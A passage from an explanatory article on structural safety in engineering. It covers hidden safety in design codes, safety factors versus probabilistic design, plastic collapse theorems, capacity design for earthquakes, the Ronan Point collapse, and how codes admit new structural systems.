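| 5% | 2.30 | 1.1% | 2 times |
| 10% | 2.04 | 2.1% | 4 times |
| 20% | 1.49 | 6.8% | 12 times |
| 30% | 0.86 | 20% | 35 times |

Even in the last row, four in five beams survive, so in one sense the margin has absorbed a very large error. But the error used up the allowance for heavy loads and weak steel, which still occur.

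Scatter in the formula does less harm than a bias of similar size. If the formula were right on average but had a coefficient of variation of 0.20 instead of 0.06, β would be 1.9 and the probability of failure would be about five times the original. Scatter also makes some beams stronger than expected, so a weak beam may have strong neighbours, whereas a bias that overestimates strength weakens every beam designed with the formula. Steel samples from the mill would not reveal this bias, and a checker who repeated the calculation would get the designer's answer. The bias may also vary with the shape of the beam, and a search for the lightest design will then tend to select the shapes whose strength the formula overestimates most.

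### Hidden safety

Codes more often err on the safe side, using simple models that deliberately overstate a load or understate a strength. Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, count the resulting extra strength as a third source of safety, alongside the safety factors and the choice of nominal values. Nobody needs to know how large it is as long as everyone uses the same models, because committees calibrated the factors to structures designed with those models.

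Replacing a simple model with a more accurate one can make a building less safe, even if the engineer applies every factor in the code. The better model's predictions usually scatter less, which makes structures safer, but they also lack the simple model's conservative bias, which makes structures weaker on average. The building is less safe if the second effect is larger.

Teichgräber and colleagues worked this out for wind. Under the Eurocode, the wind load on a building is the product of four numbers: the region's wind pressure, read from a map, and coefficients for terrain and height, the building's shape, and its size and tendency to vibrate. The researchers compared this method with on-site wind measurements and wind tunnel tests for a range of representative structures. The table gives their results relative to the standard Eurocode method.

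| Part of the model replaced | Average design strength | Probability of failure | Extra load factor needed | Average design strength with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Terrain and height | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Shape | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Size and vibration | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

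The first two rows show the two effects. For both parts of the model, the researchers put the true value at 80 percent of the Eurocode's on average. The map is imprecise for any particular site, with a coefficient of variation of 0.30, and local measurements cut that to 0.10. This gain in accuracy nearly offsets the caution lost by replacing the Eurocode's higher values. The terrain formula was already fairly accurate, with a coefficient of variation of 0.15, so better data improve it less and the probability of failure triples.

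With all four parts replaced, the annual probability of failure rises from about 3 in 100,000 to about 13 in 100,000. Raising the Eurocode's wind factor from 1.5 to 1.8, an extra factor of 1.20, restores the original probability. The structures still need 30 percent less strength on average than under the standard method, because under the better model the required strength is higher at windy sites and lower at sheltered ones. The saving in material would be smaller, partly because stiffness often determines the size of a member, as it did for the floor beam.

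These numbers depend on estimates of how far each model is from the truth, and nobody knows the exact wind load on a building. Teichgräber and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to those estimates, and they do not offer 1.20 as a general correction. Another advanced model would need its own factor. The direction of the effect is less doubtful. An engineer who replaces a cautious model with a more accurate one but keeps the old factors gives up some margin without any record of it.

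### Dangers without a probability

Engineers who favour probability have long wanted to do away with safety factors. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, an early statement of their case, notes that strength and load both vary, so the ratio between them is a distribution and a single factor marks only one point on it. The paper concludes that the probability of failure should replace the factor as the only rational measure of safety.

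In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011), the philosophers of technology Doorn and Hansson argue for keeping both. They accept that probabilistic risk assessment helps engineers set priorities and judge the effect of safety measures, but in most applications the uncertainties are too great for it to yield an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that cannot be given a meaningful probability, a point Hansson had already made about safety measures in general in *Safe Design* (2006). For example, no engineer today can estimate the chance that a tenant forty years from now will install a kind of machine that does not yet exist, but a floor with spare strength may still carry it.

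The probabilists can reply that in the Bayesian approach a probability expresses a degree of belief and need not be a measured frequency, so an engineer who lacks data can state a judgment and widen the distribution. The group behind the American load factors did much the same when it allowed 0.20 for error in the live load model. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that this approach should in principle cover all the uncertainties. He also notes that in practice engineers still rely on other protections, such as quality assurance and robustness, which means designing a structure so that local damage does not bring down the whole.

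His answer works for dangers that an engineer can name. The live load model was a known source of error, and 0.20 was a reasonable guess at its size. But the calculation leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of, and on these Doorn and Hansson have the stronger argument. Their argument still does not settle how large a factor should be, since an unknown danger gives no reason to choose 1.67 over 1.3. In practice, the factor's size comes from experience with buildings that stayed standing, which faced unforeseen dangers as well as expected ones.

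*On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) describes how British engineers used a safety factor of 2.0 for reinforcing steel until 1939, when a wartime shortage led the British Standards Institution to cut it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war the profession judged the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. This history is consistent with the view in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) that these rules are methods for reaching a decision, not criteria of what makes the decision right. Meeting the factor is neither necessary nor sufficient for a beam to be safe.

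### Calculated and observed failure rates

Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, compared the median probability of failure in published calculations with the median observed rate of collapse. For most types of structure, the observed rate was lower, although one would expect it to be higher because reliability calculations leave out human error.

| Structure | Calculated failures per million a year | Observed collapses per million a year | Ratio |
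|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 200 | 117 | 1.71 |
| Dams | 346 | 302 | 1.15 |
| Tunnels | 530 | 215 | 2.47 |
| Retaining walls | 1,350 | 814 | 1.66 |
| Buildings | 10.6 | 3.3 | 3.21 |
| Wind turbines | 123 | 94 | 1.31 |
| Nuclear power plants | 20.4 | 23.1 | 0.88 |

Proske finds that calculated failure probabilities are typically about twice the observed collapse rates, and attributes the difference to safety that the calculations leave out, such as cautious assumptions and quality control. *Comparison of the collapse frequency and failure probability of buildings* also finds calculated probabilities higher on average than observed rates, though the rates vary considerably between countries. The observed collapses include those caused by mistakes, so the uncounted reserve against ordinary overload is probably larger than the ratio indicates.

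The agreement to within a factor of two or three is less impressive than it looks, because the two columns may not count the same events. A calculation often covers only one limit state of one member. Rivers cause most bridge collapses, for example by washing away the ground under a pier or piling debris against it. The flood of July 2021 in Germany brought down at least 62 bridges. If a calculation of girder strength gives a rate similar to that of actual collapses, the match is largely coincidence and is not evidence that the girder formula is accurate.

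The causes of bridge collapse have also changed. According to figures Proske cites, lack of knowledge caused more than half of collapses before 1900 and causes almost none today, while the share due to natural hazards rose from 5 to 30 percent. Bridges have become safer over the same period. Codes probably deserve part of the credit, but training, inspection and maintenance improved too, and the collapse figures don't show how much each contributed.

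### Which mistakes a margin absorbs

Researchers have studied gross errors by collecting cases of failure. *Analysis of Structural Failures* assesses 23 major structural accidents against a list of possible causes other than random variation in load and strength, and finds that human error was the dominant reason. In Switzerland, Matousek and Schneider examined the structure of the safety problem in building in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976). *Errors in Structural Engineering* cites a survey of 800 construction failures that Matousek presented in 1977.

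A collection of failures, however large, can show how mistakes lead to collapse, but not how often engineers and builders make the same mistakes in structures that stay up. Code committees have trouble accounting for errors partly because they lack this figure. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* examines this difficulty with simple mathematical models. The rate of error also depends on who does the work, whereas a code has one set of factors for everybody.

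Whether a beam survives a mistake depends first on the size of the mistake. The steel beam's average strength is 1.7 times the average of the largest load it meets in 50 years. If the designer forgets a partition that adds 10 percent to the load, β drops from 2.5 to 2.1 and the beam will almost certainly stand. If the owner turns the building into a library and the books triple the live load, the average load rises to 7.05, above the average strength of 5.23, and the beam will probably fail. Thoft-Christensen's builder, who puts in 20-millimetre bars where the drawing shows 40, leaves a beam with a quarter of its steel and roughly a quarter of its bending strength, which is a greater loss than any ordinary safety factor covers.

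No margin, however large, protects against some mistakes, because they involve something the calculation leaves out. The short strength formula for the floor beam assumes that the floor holds the beam's top edge in place. If a builder loads the beam before the floor is there to hold it, the beam may buckle sideways at a fraction of the calculated moment. The factor of 0.90 does not help because it lowers the calculated moment at which the steel yields, and this beam buckles before the steel yields. Similarly, a stronger girder does not help a bridge whose pier foundation has failed.

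The number of parts that share a mistake also matters. One weak beam can often pass some of its load to neighbouring beams, but if the designer used the same wrong number for every beam on the floor, the neighbouring beams have no spare capacity.

Codes could cover larger mistakes with larger safety factors, but every structure would then need more material because of errors in a few. Designers would have to make every beam 2.3 times as strong as it is now just so that one built with a quarter of its intended strength could carry the average load. An inspector with a tape measure can instead find the wrong reinforcing bars before the concrete is poured.

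## Why simple checks can be trusted

The floor beam calculation assumed supports that let the ends turn freely. In a real building, the connections to the columns resist turning by an amount that nobody measures, and one column may have sunk a little further than the other, so the real moment at the middle is probably not 266 kip-feet. A checker who gets the same figure as the designer has confirmed the arithmetic but not the forces the steel actually carries. The check is still reliable, as long as the steel can stretch, because of a theorem that engineers worked out around the middle of the twentieth century.

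### A table with four legs

Jacques Heyman, who belonged to the Cambridge team that developed the theory for steel frames, explains the difficulty with a restaurant table in *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings* (2018). The laws of balance supply three equations for the forces in the legs, enough for a table with three legs but not four. Engineers call a structure redundant when it has more supports than balance requires. They find the missing equation by calculating how much the parts deform, and a computer can then calculate an exact force for each of the four legs. But a stiff table on a hard pavement rocks, and a leg that clears the ground by even a fraction of a millimetre carries no load, even if the computer has calculated one for it.

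Steel frames have the same problem. Builders never set every column footing at exactly the level shown on the drawings, and footings later settle by small, unknown amounts. These small differences can greatly change the forces in the frame. Heyman concludes that no one can calculate the actual state of a structure.

*On Hambly's Paradox* (2020) works through a numerical version of the problem devised by the engineer Edmund Hambly. When a milkmaid weighing 600 newtons sits on a three-legged stool, each leg carries 200 newtons. With four legs, each would carry 150 if they shared the load equally, but if the stool rocks, two diagonally opposite legs may briefly carry 300 each. Since any leg might be one of those two, all four apparently have to be designed for 300 newtons, which is 50% more than each leg of the three-legged stool carries.

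The paradox disappears if the legs are ductile, meaning that they can deform far without losing strength. Suppose each leg starts to squash at 150 newtons and keeps carrying 150 as it shortens. The two loaded legs shorten until the other two touch the floor and carry some of the load. All four then carry 150 newtons each, so the designer doesn't need to know which legs touched first.

The general rule is the lower-bound theorem, which Heyman calls the safe theorem. If an engineer can find a set of internal forces that balances the loads on a ductile structure and nowhere exceeds its strength, the structure will not collapse under those loads. The forces do not have to be the ones actually present in the structure. For the stool, four forces of 150 newtons are one such set.

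The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the structure collapsed even though such a set of forces existed, all below full strength. As the structure moved, the loads would do as much work as the yielding parts absorbed at full strength. The proposed forces also balance the loads, so they would have to absorb the same work in the same movement. But forces below full strength would absorb less, so the structure cannot collapse.

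### A beam with built-in ends

Suppose thick walls now keep both ends of the W18×50 floor beam from turning. The load then bends the beam at its ends as well as in the middle. Balance requires the end moment and the middle moment to add up to *wL*²/8, but does not determine how much of it each carries. Elastic theory, which assumes the beam will spring back, assigns two-thirds to the ends and one-third to the middle, or *wL*²/12 and *wL*²/24.

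As the load grows, the ends are the first to reach the beam's nominal strength of 421 kip-feet, which engineers call the plastic moment, Mp. This happens when *w* is 12Mp/*L*², or 4.12 kips per foot. They then turn like stiff hinges while still resisting 421 kip-feet, so the middle has to take any further load. When the middle reaches Mp too, the beam has three "plastic hinges" and collapses. At that point Mp + Mp = *wL*²/8, so

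wL²/16 = Mp

and the collapse load is 16Mp/*L*², or 5.50 kips per foot. That is a third more than the load at which the ends yielded, the same ratio that Budapest University of Technology and Economics' *Problem 9.4. Plastic failure load* finds for a beam of this kind.

*Plastic Capacity Examples* (Haukaas, 2024) reaches the same result by comparing work done with work absorbed. If each end turns through a small angle θ, the middle hinge turns through 2θ, and the three hinges absorb 4θMp. The total load *wL* drops by an average of *L*θ/4 and does work of *wL*²θ/4. Setting the two equal gives *w* = 16Mp/*L*².

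If one support sinks, the moment at the other end increases by about 66 kip-feet for every inch of settlement, according to elastic theory, so that end yields earlier.

| Settlement of one support | Load at first plastic hinge, kips per foot | Load at collapse, kips per foot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 5.50 |
| 1 inch | 3.48 | 5.50 |
| 2 inches | 2.83 | 5.50 |

The settlement changes the beam's initial moments, but at collapse all three hinges carry Mp either way. *Why Plastic Design* (Beedle, 1956) reports that early German tests by Maier-Leibnitz confirmed that support settlement did not change the ultimate capacity of continuous beams. According to Driscoll and Beedle, most major American building specifications had adopted plastic design, which uses the collapse load directly, by early 1960.

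A designer can also apply the theorem without calculating the collapse load. One designer might ignore the walls' grip, so that the end moments are zero, and set *wL*²/8 equal to Mp, which gives a permitted load of 2.75 kips per foot. Another might use the elastic moments and get 4.12, and a third might divide the moment evenly and get 5.50. All three sets of moments balance the load, so all three answers are safe, although the first wastes half the beam's strength. A checker can approve any of them by adding up the moments and comparing the largest with 421. *Plastic Capacity Analysis by Hand* (Haukaas, 2024) describes a capacity found this way as either correct or too low. The computer's four leg forces also balance the load, so they are useful even though they don't describe the real table.

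Guessing how a structure will collapse is riskier. An engineer who wrongly puts the third hinge a quarter of the way along the beam will calculate a collapse load of 7.33 kips per foot, which is a third too high. Haukaas warns that the result of this kind of calculation is either correct or unsafe, so engineers have to try several patterns of collapse and keep the lowest result. A checker would have to consider whether the designer had missed a worse pattern, whereas with the safe theorem one valid set of forces is enough.

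### What the theorem requires

Suppose the beam had the same bending strength but was made of a brittle material, like the cast iron in the Dee bridge. At 4.12 kips per foot its ends would crack instead of turning. Cracked ends resist no moment, so the middle would have to carry *wL*²/8, which is one and a half times its strength. The beam would collapse at three-quarters of the load that a ductile beam could carry. If one support had sunk by an inch, it would collapse at 3.48 kips per foot. An engineer would therefore have to know the settlement to know how much load the beam could carry, and a set of forces that balanced on paper would not show that the beam was safe. Ductility adds a reserve of strength, and it also allows a checker to ignore the unknown history of the structure.

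Structural steel is more ductile than a frame needs it to be. Beedle estimates that the most heavily strained steel in a frame at its maximum load has stretched by about 1.5 percent, and that ordinary structural steel breaks only after stretching 15 to 25 times as much. Concrete members have to be designed to be ductile. Caprani (2008), in *Plastic Analysis*, notes that they must be under-reinforced, with little enough steel that the bars yield before the concrete crushes. Adding bars beyond that point makes a beam stronger but brittle.

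The theorem fails in a similar way when a part buckles. A slender stool leg bows sideways and then carries less than before, so it cannot hold its 150 newtons while the other legs come into contact. The steel specification limits flange width partly because a thin flange can buckle before the beam has turned far enough to share its load. Building in the ends of the floor beam puts its bottom edge in compression near the walls, where it can buckle because the floor holds only the top edge in place. The designer has to brace the bottom edge or use a lower strength there. Heyman's textbook *Basic Structural Theory*, as summarised by AbeBooks, argues that buckling calls for a higher safety factor than plain strength does.

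The structure's movements must also be small. *Structural and Stress Analysis* limits the theorems to structures whose displacements do not change how the loads act. This excludes a tall frame that leans so far that its own weight pushes it further over. The loads should also be reasonably steady, because many repetitions of a modest load can crack metal by fatigue. The theorem concerns only collapse, so a designer cannot use it to work out how far a floor will sag.

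Stone is brittle, yet Heyman extended the theorem to arches and vaults in 1966. He assumed that the stones never crush or slide and resist no tension, so the joints can open and act as hinges. An arch is then safe if a line of thrust, the path compression takes through it, fits inside the masonry. A semicircular arch carrying its own weight needs a ring with a thickness just over 10 percent of its radius. Heyman describes a ring with a thickness of 20 percent as having a "geometrical factor of safety" of 2.

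Bagi shows in *When Heyman's Safe Theorem of Rigid Block Systems Fails* that this extension has exceptions, at least in the later version that allows tension inside the stones and forbids it only at the joints. In one example, a growing load tips a roof block off its support, although on paper forces that include friction at the joints would balance the load. In another, a block on a tilting tower balances exactly on an edge, and the slightest push topples it. Bagi acknowledges that the theorem has worked in a vast number of real cases, and that any engineer could see these simple structures will fall. But a complex building could hide a similar weakness, and a computer program relying on the theorem would pass it unless the program also checked that the theorem's conditions held.

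### Choosing where a building will yield

The theorem assumes that the loads are known, but the loads from an earthquake are not. Capacity design deals with this by limiting the force that the shaking can pass from one part of a building to another. Robert Park and Thomas Paulay, of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, developed the method in the 1970s. Fardis (2018), in *Capacity design*, traces the basic idea to a 1961 American book by Blume, Newmark and Corning, and credits Paulay with developing it further and spreading it.

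Paulay explains this with a chain in *Seismic Design in Reinforced Concrete*. If one link is ductile and stretches at a known force, the other links never have to carry much more than that force, however hard someone pulls. They can be brittle as long as they are stronger than the ductile link. A building's designer therefore chooses the parts that will yield, gives them the reinforcement they need to stretch repeatedly, and makes everything else strong enough not to fail while they yield.

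In a concrete frame, the parts that yield are usually the ends of the beams. If the beams yield on many floors, the sideways movement spreads over the height of the building. If the columns instead yield at the top and bottom of a single storey, that storey takes nearly all the movement and may collapse, which engineers call a soft-storey failure.

Comparing nominal strengths is not enough to ensure that the columns are stronger than the beams. Steel is often stronger than specified and hardens as it stretches, and the builder may have put in extra bars. According to Paulay, a yielding section can reach 1.25 to 1.60 times its calculated strength. At a factor of 1.4, a beam with a calculated strength of 100 units can deliver 140 units to the joint, or 70 to each column if the columns above and below share the moment equally. The split may be unequal because the building vibrates in several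 ways at once, so the New Zealand code multiplies column moments by a further factor of 1.3 to 1.9. With a factor of 1.5, each column needs a strength of 105 units.

Under this method, extra strength in the wrong place can make a building less safe. If a builder adds extra steel to the beams, they can impose a larger moment on the columns, and the columns may then yield first. Paulay advises designers not to make beams stronger than necessary, since stronger beams require stronger columns and perhaps larger foundations. To even out the beams, he allows the designer to reduce the largest elastic moment in a span by up to 30 percent, provided that other sections make up the difference and the forces still balance. The safe theorem also justifies this reduction, and the limit is meant to prevent wide cracks in moderate earthquakes.

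The same reasoning applies to brittle failures within a part, such as shear in concrete. The designer calculates the greatest shear force that can arise while a beam is yielding in bending, and gives the beam more shear strength than that. In a tall concrete wall, the designer confines yielding to the base, where the special reinforcement goes, and makes the storeys above strong enough to remain elastic.

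Paulay writes that the designer can "tell the structure what to do" however severe the earthquake. This is largely right for forces, but a stronger earthquake stretches the yielding parts further, and they will eventually break, so the designer still needs to estimate how far the building will move. Yielding also damages the building. After the 2010 and 2011 Christchurch earthquakes, owners seldom found it economic to repair ductile buildings designed by these principles.

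The 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, showed what happens without a planned order of strength. Park (2000), in *Improving the Resistance of Structures to Earthquakes*, reports that it killed about 6,500 people and destroyed or severely damaged over 1,000 buildings. Older buildings failed mainly by soft-storey collapse. Park blames beams stronger than their columns, columns that lacked ductility, and broken connections in braced frames. Buildings designed to Japan's 1981 code generally did very well. That revision was the largest since 1924, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one rule, but capacity design is meant to prevent the kind of collapse seen in the older buildings. Codes in earthquake regions also restrict which framing systems a designer may use.

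### When a wall disappears

A redundant structure can lose a part and still stand if the remaining parts can carry the lost part's load. Caprani quotes the Irish professor Sean de Courcy, who used to say that "a structure only collapses when it has exhausted all means of standing". The built-in beam can lose its resistance to rotation at both ends and still stand as a simple beam if the load is below 2.75 kips per foot.

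Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in east London, had no such reserve. London Museum's *Built to fail* reports that on 16 May 1968, when the building was barely two months old, a fairly small gas explosion on the 18th floor brought down one corner of the tower and killed five people. A tenant's match ignited the gas, which the public inquiry traced to a faulty nut on a cooker hose, according to Building's *What went wrong and why*.

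The builders had assembled the block from large concrete panels without a frame, so each wall panel held up the floor and walls above it. The explosion pushed out a wall, the flats above lost their support, and the falling concrete broke the floors beneath. Two days after the collapse, two government advisers calculated that a critical joint would fail at 1.4 pounds per square inch. In a full-size test in August 1968, the joint failed at 1.8, according to Inside Housing.

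The inquiry found that most engineers working on tall blocks of this type had not considered progressive collapse, in which one local failure sets off the next. Building (1968) reported agreement at the inquiry that no code of practice existed for such industrialised buildings. Engineers could check each panel against its ordinary loads without considering what would happen if one were lost.

In 1970, Britain changed its building regulations to require designers of buildings with five or more storeys to prevent disproportionate collapse, meaning damage far out of proportion to its cause. Designers can tie the floors and walls together so that the structure can bridge a gap. They can also remove one supporting member at a time in the calculation and show that the collapse stays within a small area of floor. If losing a member would cause too much damage, they can treat that member as a "key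 element" and make it strong enough to resist 34 kilonewtons per square metre, or about 5 pounds per square inch. This is nearly three times the pressure at which the Ronan Point joint failed.

A checker can remove a member on paper without estimating how likely an explosion is or knowing what might cause the damage, which could be gas, a lorry or a badly placed bolt. The checker takes away a wall and repeats the usual test, looking for forces that balance the loads without exceeding the strength of what remains. The joints must also be ductile, because they have to stretch while the load shifts to a new path. The rule does not cover an event that destroys several members at once, and it does not by itself protect older buildings. Inside Housing's *The LPS files* estimates that about 350 large-panel blocks in England still have a mains gas supply.

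### Design and inquiry

In these cases engineers avoid a hard prediction by choosing a structure that makes it unnecessary. In his book *Radical Abundance*, Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, treats this freedom as a basic difference between engineering and science. In extracts published by Farnam Street, he observes that when predictions are wrong by 10 percent for reasons nobody understands, a scientist has a puzzle to solve, but an engineer can add a margin of 50 percent and proceed with the design.

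Scientists also have to study whatever nature presents. Drexler's examples include the weather and protein folding, which nobody arranged to be easy to predict. A designer can use well-understood parts whose effects on their neighbours are predictable, add margins, and divide the system into modules that people can calculate and test separately. If scientists have three competing accounts of an animal's ancestry, at least two are wrong, but three designs for a car's suspension can all work, so a designer who cannot predict how one will behave can pick another.

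Capacity design fits this description well. Engineers can design a frame so that its beams yield first, even though nobody can predict the next earthquake. Ronan Point shows how the approach can go wrong. Engineers could analyze its standard panels one by one, but the danger lay in how the loss of one panel would affect the rest.

Engineers don't always get to choose the structure. The surveyor of a medieval cathedral must work with cracked stone and foundations that have moved by unknown amounts, and may need to know the force in a flying buttress, the sloping arch that props the high vault from outside. Heyman's method can give the smallest thrust at which the buttress will stand, but not the actual force. It can also show, with some certainty, how strong the temporary props must be if masons have to take the buttress down.

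## How codes limit the choice of form and admit new ones

Codes limit designers to structural forms that engineers have tested or watched in service. Sometimes they do this by capping a value in a formula. In the American concrete code, ACI 318, the shear strength that a beam's concrete provides rises with the square root of the concrete's compressive strength, so concrete of 14,400 pounds per square inch would provide 20 percent more shear strength than concrete of 10,000. But the designer may not enter more than 10,000 in the formula unless the beam contains a minimum amount of shear reinforcement, because researchers had tested too few beams of stronger concrete.

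### Permitted earthquake systems

For earthquakes, codes restrict the choice of whole structural systems. The American load standard, ASCE 7, assigns each building a seismic design category from A to F, based on how hard the ground may shake and how serious the building's failure would be. A table lists about 85 systems for resisting sideways forces, with the maximum height allowed for each in categories B to F. The seven entries below are from the table as it stood before the 2022 edition, with heights in feet.

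| System | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreinforced masonry walls | No limit | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Ordinary concrete moment frame | No limit | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Ordinary reinforced concrete walls | No limit | No limit | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Light wood-framed walls with wood panels | No limit | No limit | 65 | 65 | 65 |
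| Special reinforced concrete walls | No limit | No limit | 160 | 160 | 100 |
| The same walls plus a special moment frame | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Steel special moment frame | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A moment frame resists sideways force through rigid joints between its beams and columns. "Special" frames and walls have detailing that lets them yield repeatedly without breaking, as capacity design requires. "Ordinary" ones have much less of this detailing.

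Making a system stronger does not override a "not permitted" entry. The same table gives each system a response modification coefficient, R. The designer takes the force that the earthquake would exert on a building that never yielded and divides it by R. If that force is 8,000 kilonewtons, a special concrete frame, with an R of 8, must be designed to resist 1,000 kilonewtons, while an ordinary one, with an R of 3, must be designed to resist 2,667. In this calculation, the added strength makes up for the ordinary frame's lower ductility, but the standard accepts that exchange only where earthquakes are a minor threat.

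The height limits are harder to justify individually. In category D, buildings that rely on special concrete walls can be at most 160 feet tall, or 240 feet if they meet further conditions. The limit disappears if the designer adds a special moment frame that can resist at least a quarter of the earthquake force. A wall's behavior doesn't change abruptly at 160 feet, so the limit reflects the committees' judgment about how tall a building can be when it relies on walls alone.

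### Prequalified connections

Steel special moment frames can be built to any height, but AISC restricts their joints. The restriction stems from damage that engineers found in welded joints after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California (Modern Steel Construction, 2016). AISC's *Prequalified Connections for Special and Intermediate Steel Moment Frames for Seismic Applications* (2022) lists the types of beam-to-column connection that designers may use without testing them. A review panel adds a type to the list after examining tests on large specimens. According to ENR's *AISC Standard Update Includes Nine Prequalified Steel Moment Connections*, the list grew from two types in 2005 to nine in 2016. It reached eleven in 2022, counting the two bolted end-plate types as one.

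One of these types, the reduced beam section, protects the joint by weakening the beam. The fabricator cuts a shallow curve out of each side of the flanges a short way from the column, so that the beam yields there rather than at the weld. In repeated-loading tests, specimens have consistently withstood sideways movement between floors of at least 4 percent of the storey height, or about 6 inches in a 13-foot storey. They usually broke at 5 to 7 percent.

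The limits on this connection have widened since the Federal Emergency Management Agency published *Recommended Seismic Design Criteria for New Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* in 2000.

| Limit for special frames | FEMA, 2000 | AISC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal beam depth, inches | 36 | 44 |
| Beam weight, pounds per foot | 300 | 408 |
| Flange thickness, inches | 1¾ | 2⅛ |
| Nominal column depth, inches | 14 | 40 |
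| Smallest ratio of clear span to beam depth | 7 | 7 |

New tests account for most of the change. FEMA allowed only shallow columns because three specimens with deep columns had twisted considerably, and one of those columns had fractured. A later analysis suggested that the way the laboratory had held the specimens might have caused this. Columns 36 inches deep then performed well in further tests, as did a 40-inch column in more recent ones. Welded box columns are limited to 24 inches because the largest one with test data measured 24 by 24 inches.

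Other limits depend partly on judgment. Most specimens represented beams 8 to 10 times as long as they were deep. The panel thought it reasonable to allow a ratio as low as 7, since most specimens had moved well past the required 4 percent. It found no research on how smooth the flange cuts should be, so it set that limit by judgment too. It wrote no rule for sloping beams, although two specimens that sloped at 28 degrees fractured early, so designers have to decide for themselves how much slope to allow.

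A joint just outside the limits is therefore not necessarily unsafe. For bolted end plates, AISC knows of no evidence that modest departures from the tested dimensions make much difference. But a detail the limits don't cover can matter a lot. When researchers cast a concrete slab against the column of an end-plate specimen, the slab changed the way the beam bent, and the lower bolts broke early. A second specimen, with flexible material between the slab and the end plate, performed acceptably. The standard now requires that separation.

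Designers may still use a listed connection outside its limits, or an unlisted one, if they present satisfactory test evidence to the authority having jurisdiction. AISC is also revising the list, and a draft of the 2027 edition was open for public comment in autumn 2025, according to Informed Infrastructure's *AISC 358-27 Prequalified Moment Connection Standard Available for Public Review* (2025).

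### Approval outside the rules

A design that the rules do not cover can get approval in several ways, which differ in who judges the evidence and how widely the approval applies.

| Route | Who decides | Main evidence | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives clause | Local building official | Tests and expert reports | One project |
| European Technical Assessment | Assessment body chosen by a member state | Tests by an agreed method | One manufacturer's product |
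| Performance-based design | Building official, advised by reviewers | Simulation of the whole building | One building |
| FEMA P-695 | Peer reviewers, then a code committee | Tests and simulated collapses | Every building of a defined type |

The alternatives clause is the most general. The International Building Code permits any material, design or method that it does not describe, if the building official approves it. *2024 IBC Update*, Thomas's training course on the code, lists the conditions for approval. The alternative must be at least equal to what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, durability and safety. Tests must be on a large enough scale to predict how the finished construction will perform, and the official must approve who carries them out. The official can also require a peer reviewer's report.

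The clause shifts the burden of proof to the applicant when a design falls outside the rules. For a design within the rules, a committee has already judged the evidence, so the designer only has to show that the numbers comply, and an official who wants to refuse it must find a rule that it breaks. Outside the rules, the applicant must prove that the design is equal to what the code requires and pay for any technical report the official asks for. Any remaining doubt counts against the design, though an official who refuses it must give reasons in writing. For earthquakes, ASCE's *Seismic Design Criteria* prohibits any alternative unless the authority approves it on evidence of at least equal strength, durability and seismic resistance.

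A design is exempt from this procedure if it complies with a separate performance code from the same publisher, but the exemption does not cover structural materials or structural designs. It also has little effect where the performance code has no legal force. For that reason, a Washington State committee proposed removing the exemption from the state's fire code (Washington State Building Code Council, *Alternative Materials, Design, and Methods of Construction and Equipment*, 2024).

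In the European Union, a manufacturer whose product isn't covered by the common European standards can apply for a European Technical Assessment. An assessment body and its counterparts in other countries first agree on which properties to measure and how. The body then publishes results such as the product's strength or fire resistance, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it in every member state. National rules and the building's designer still determine whether the measured performance is enough for a given use.

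### Simulated collapse

An applicant who must prove that a new system is "at least equal" to the permitted ones needs a way to measure both. Committees long had no agreed method for earthquake-resisting systems. They chose R factors from 1978 onward largely by judgment and by comparison with systems already in use, according to Applied Technology Council's *Quantification of Building Seismic Performance Factors*. The council, an American engineering research organisation, developed a procedure that FEMA published in 2009 as report P-695.

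1. The developer writes design rules for the new system, proposes a trial value of R, and tests the system's parts in a laboratory.
2. The developer designs a set of archetypes, which are representative buildings that cover the heights, layouts and uses the system is meant for.
3. For each archetype, the developer builds a computer model that can follow damage all the way to collapse, and adjusts it to match the tests.
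4. The developer runs each model through a fixed set of recorded earthquakes and scales them up until half of them bring the building down.
5. Dividing that intensity by the intensity of the maximum considered earthquake, the very rare shaking on which the code bases its design forces, gives the collapse margin ratio.
6. Peer reviewers compare the ratio with a required value, which depends on how good the rules, tests and models are.

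If the ratio is too low, the developer can reduce R (which makes the buildings stronger), improve the detailing, or drop the tallest archetypes. The developer then repeats the analysis.

Suppose the maximum considered earthquake at a site has an intensity of 1.5 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and half the records cause collapse at 3.0 g. The collapse margin ratio is 2.0. (The full procedure adjusts the ratio because rare earthquakes have a different mix of fast and slow shaking, a step left out here.) A ratio of 2.0 does not mean that collapse is impossible at 1.5 g, because some earthquakes are more damaging than others of the same intensity and the model may be wrong. P-695 combines these uncertainties in one figure:

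u = √(0.40² + a² + b² + c²)

The 0.40 covers the differences between earthquakes. The other terms cover the design rules, the test data and the models, each of which the reviewers rate as superior (0.10), good (0.20), fair (0.35) or poor (0.50). If the logarithm of the collapse intensity follows a normal distribution, the probability of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than −ln(ratio)/u.

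| Rating on all three counts | u | Probability of collapse with a ratio of 2.0 | Ratio needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 0.44 | 5.6% | 1.75 |
| Good | 0.53 | 9.5% | 1.97 |
| Fair | 0.73 | 17% | 2.54 |

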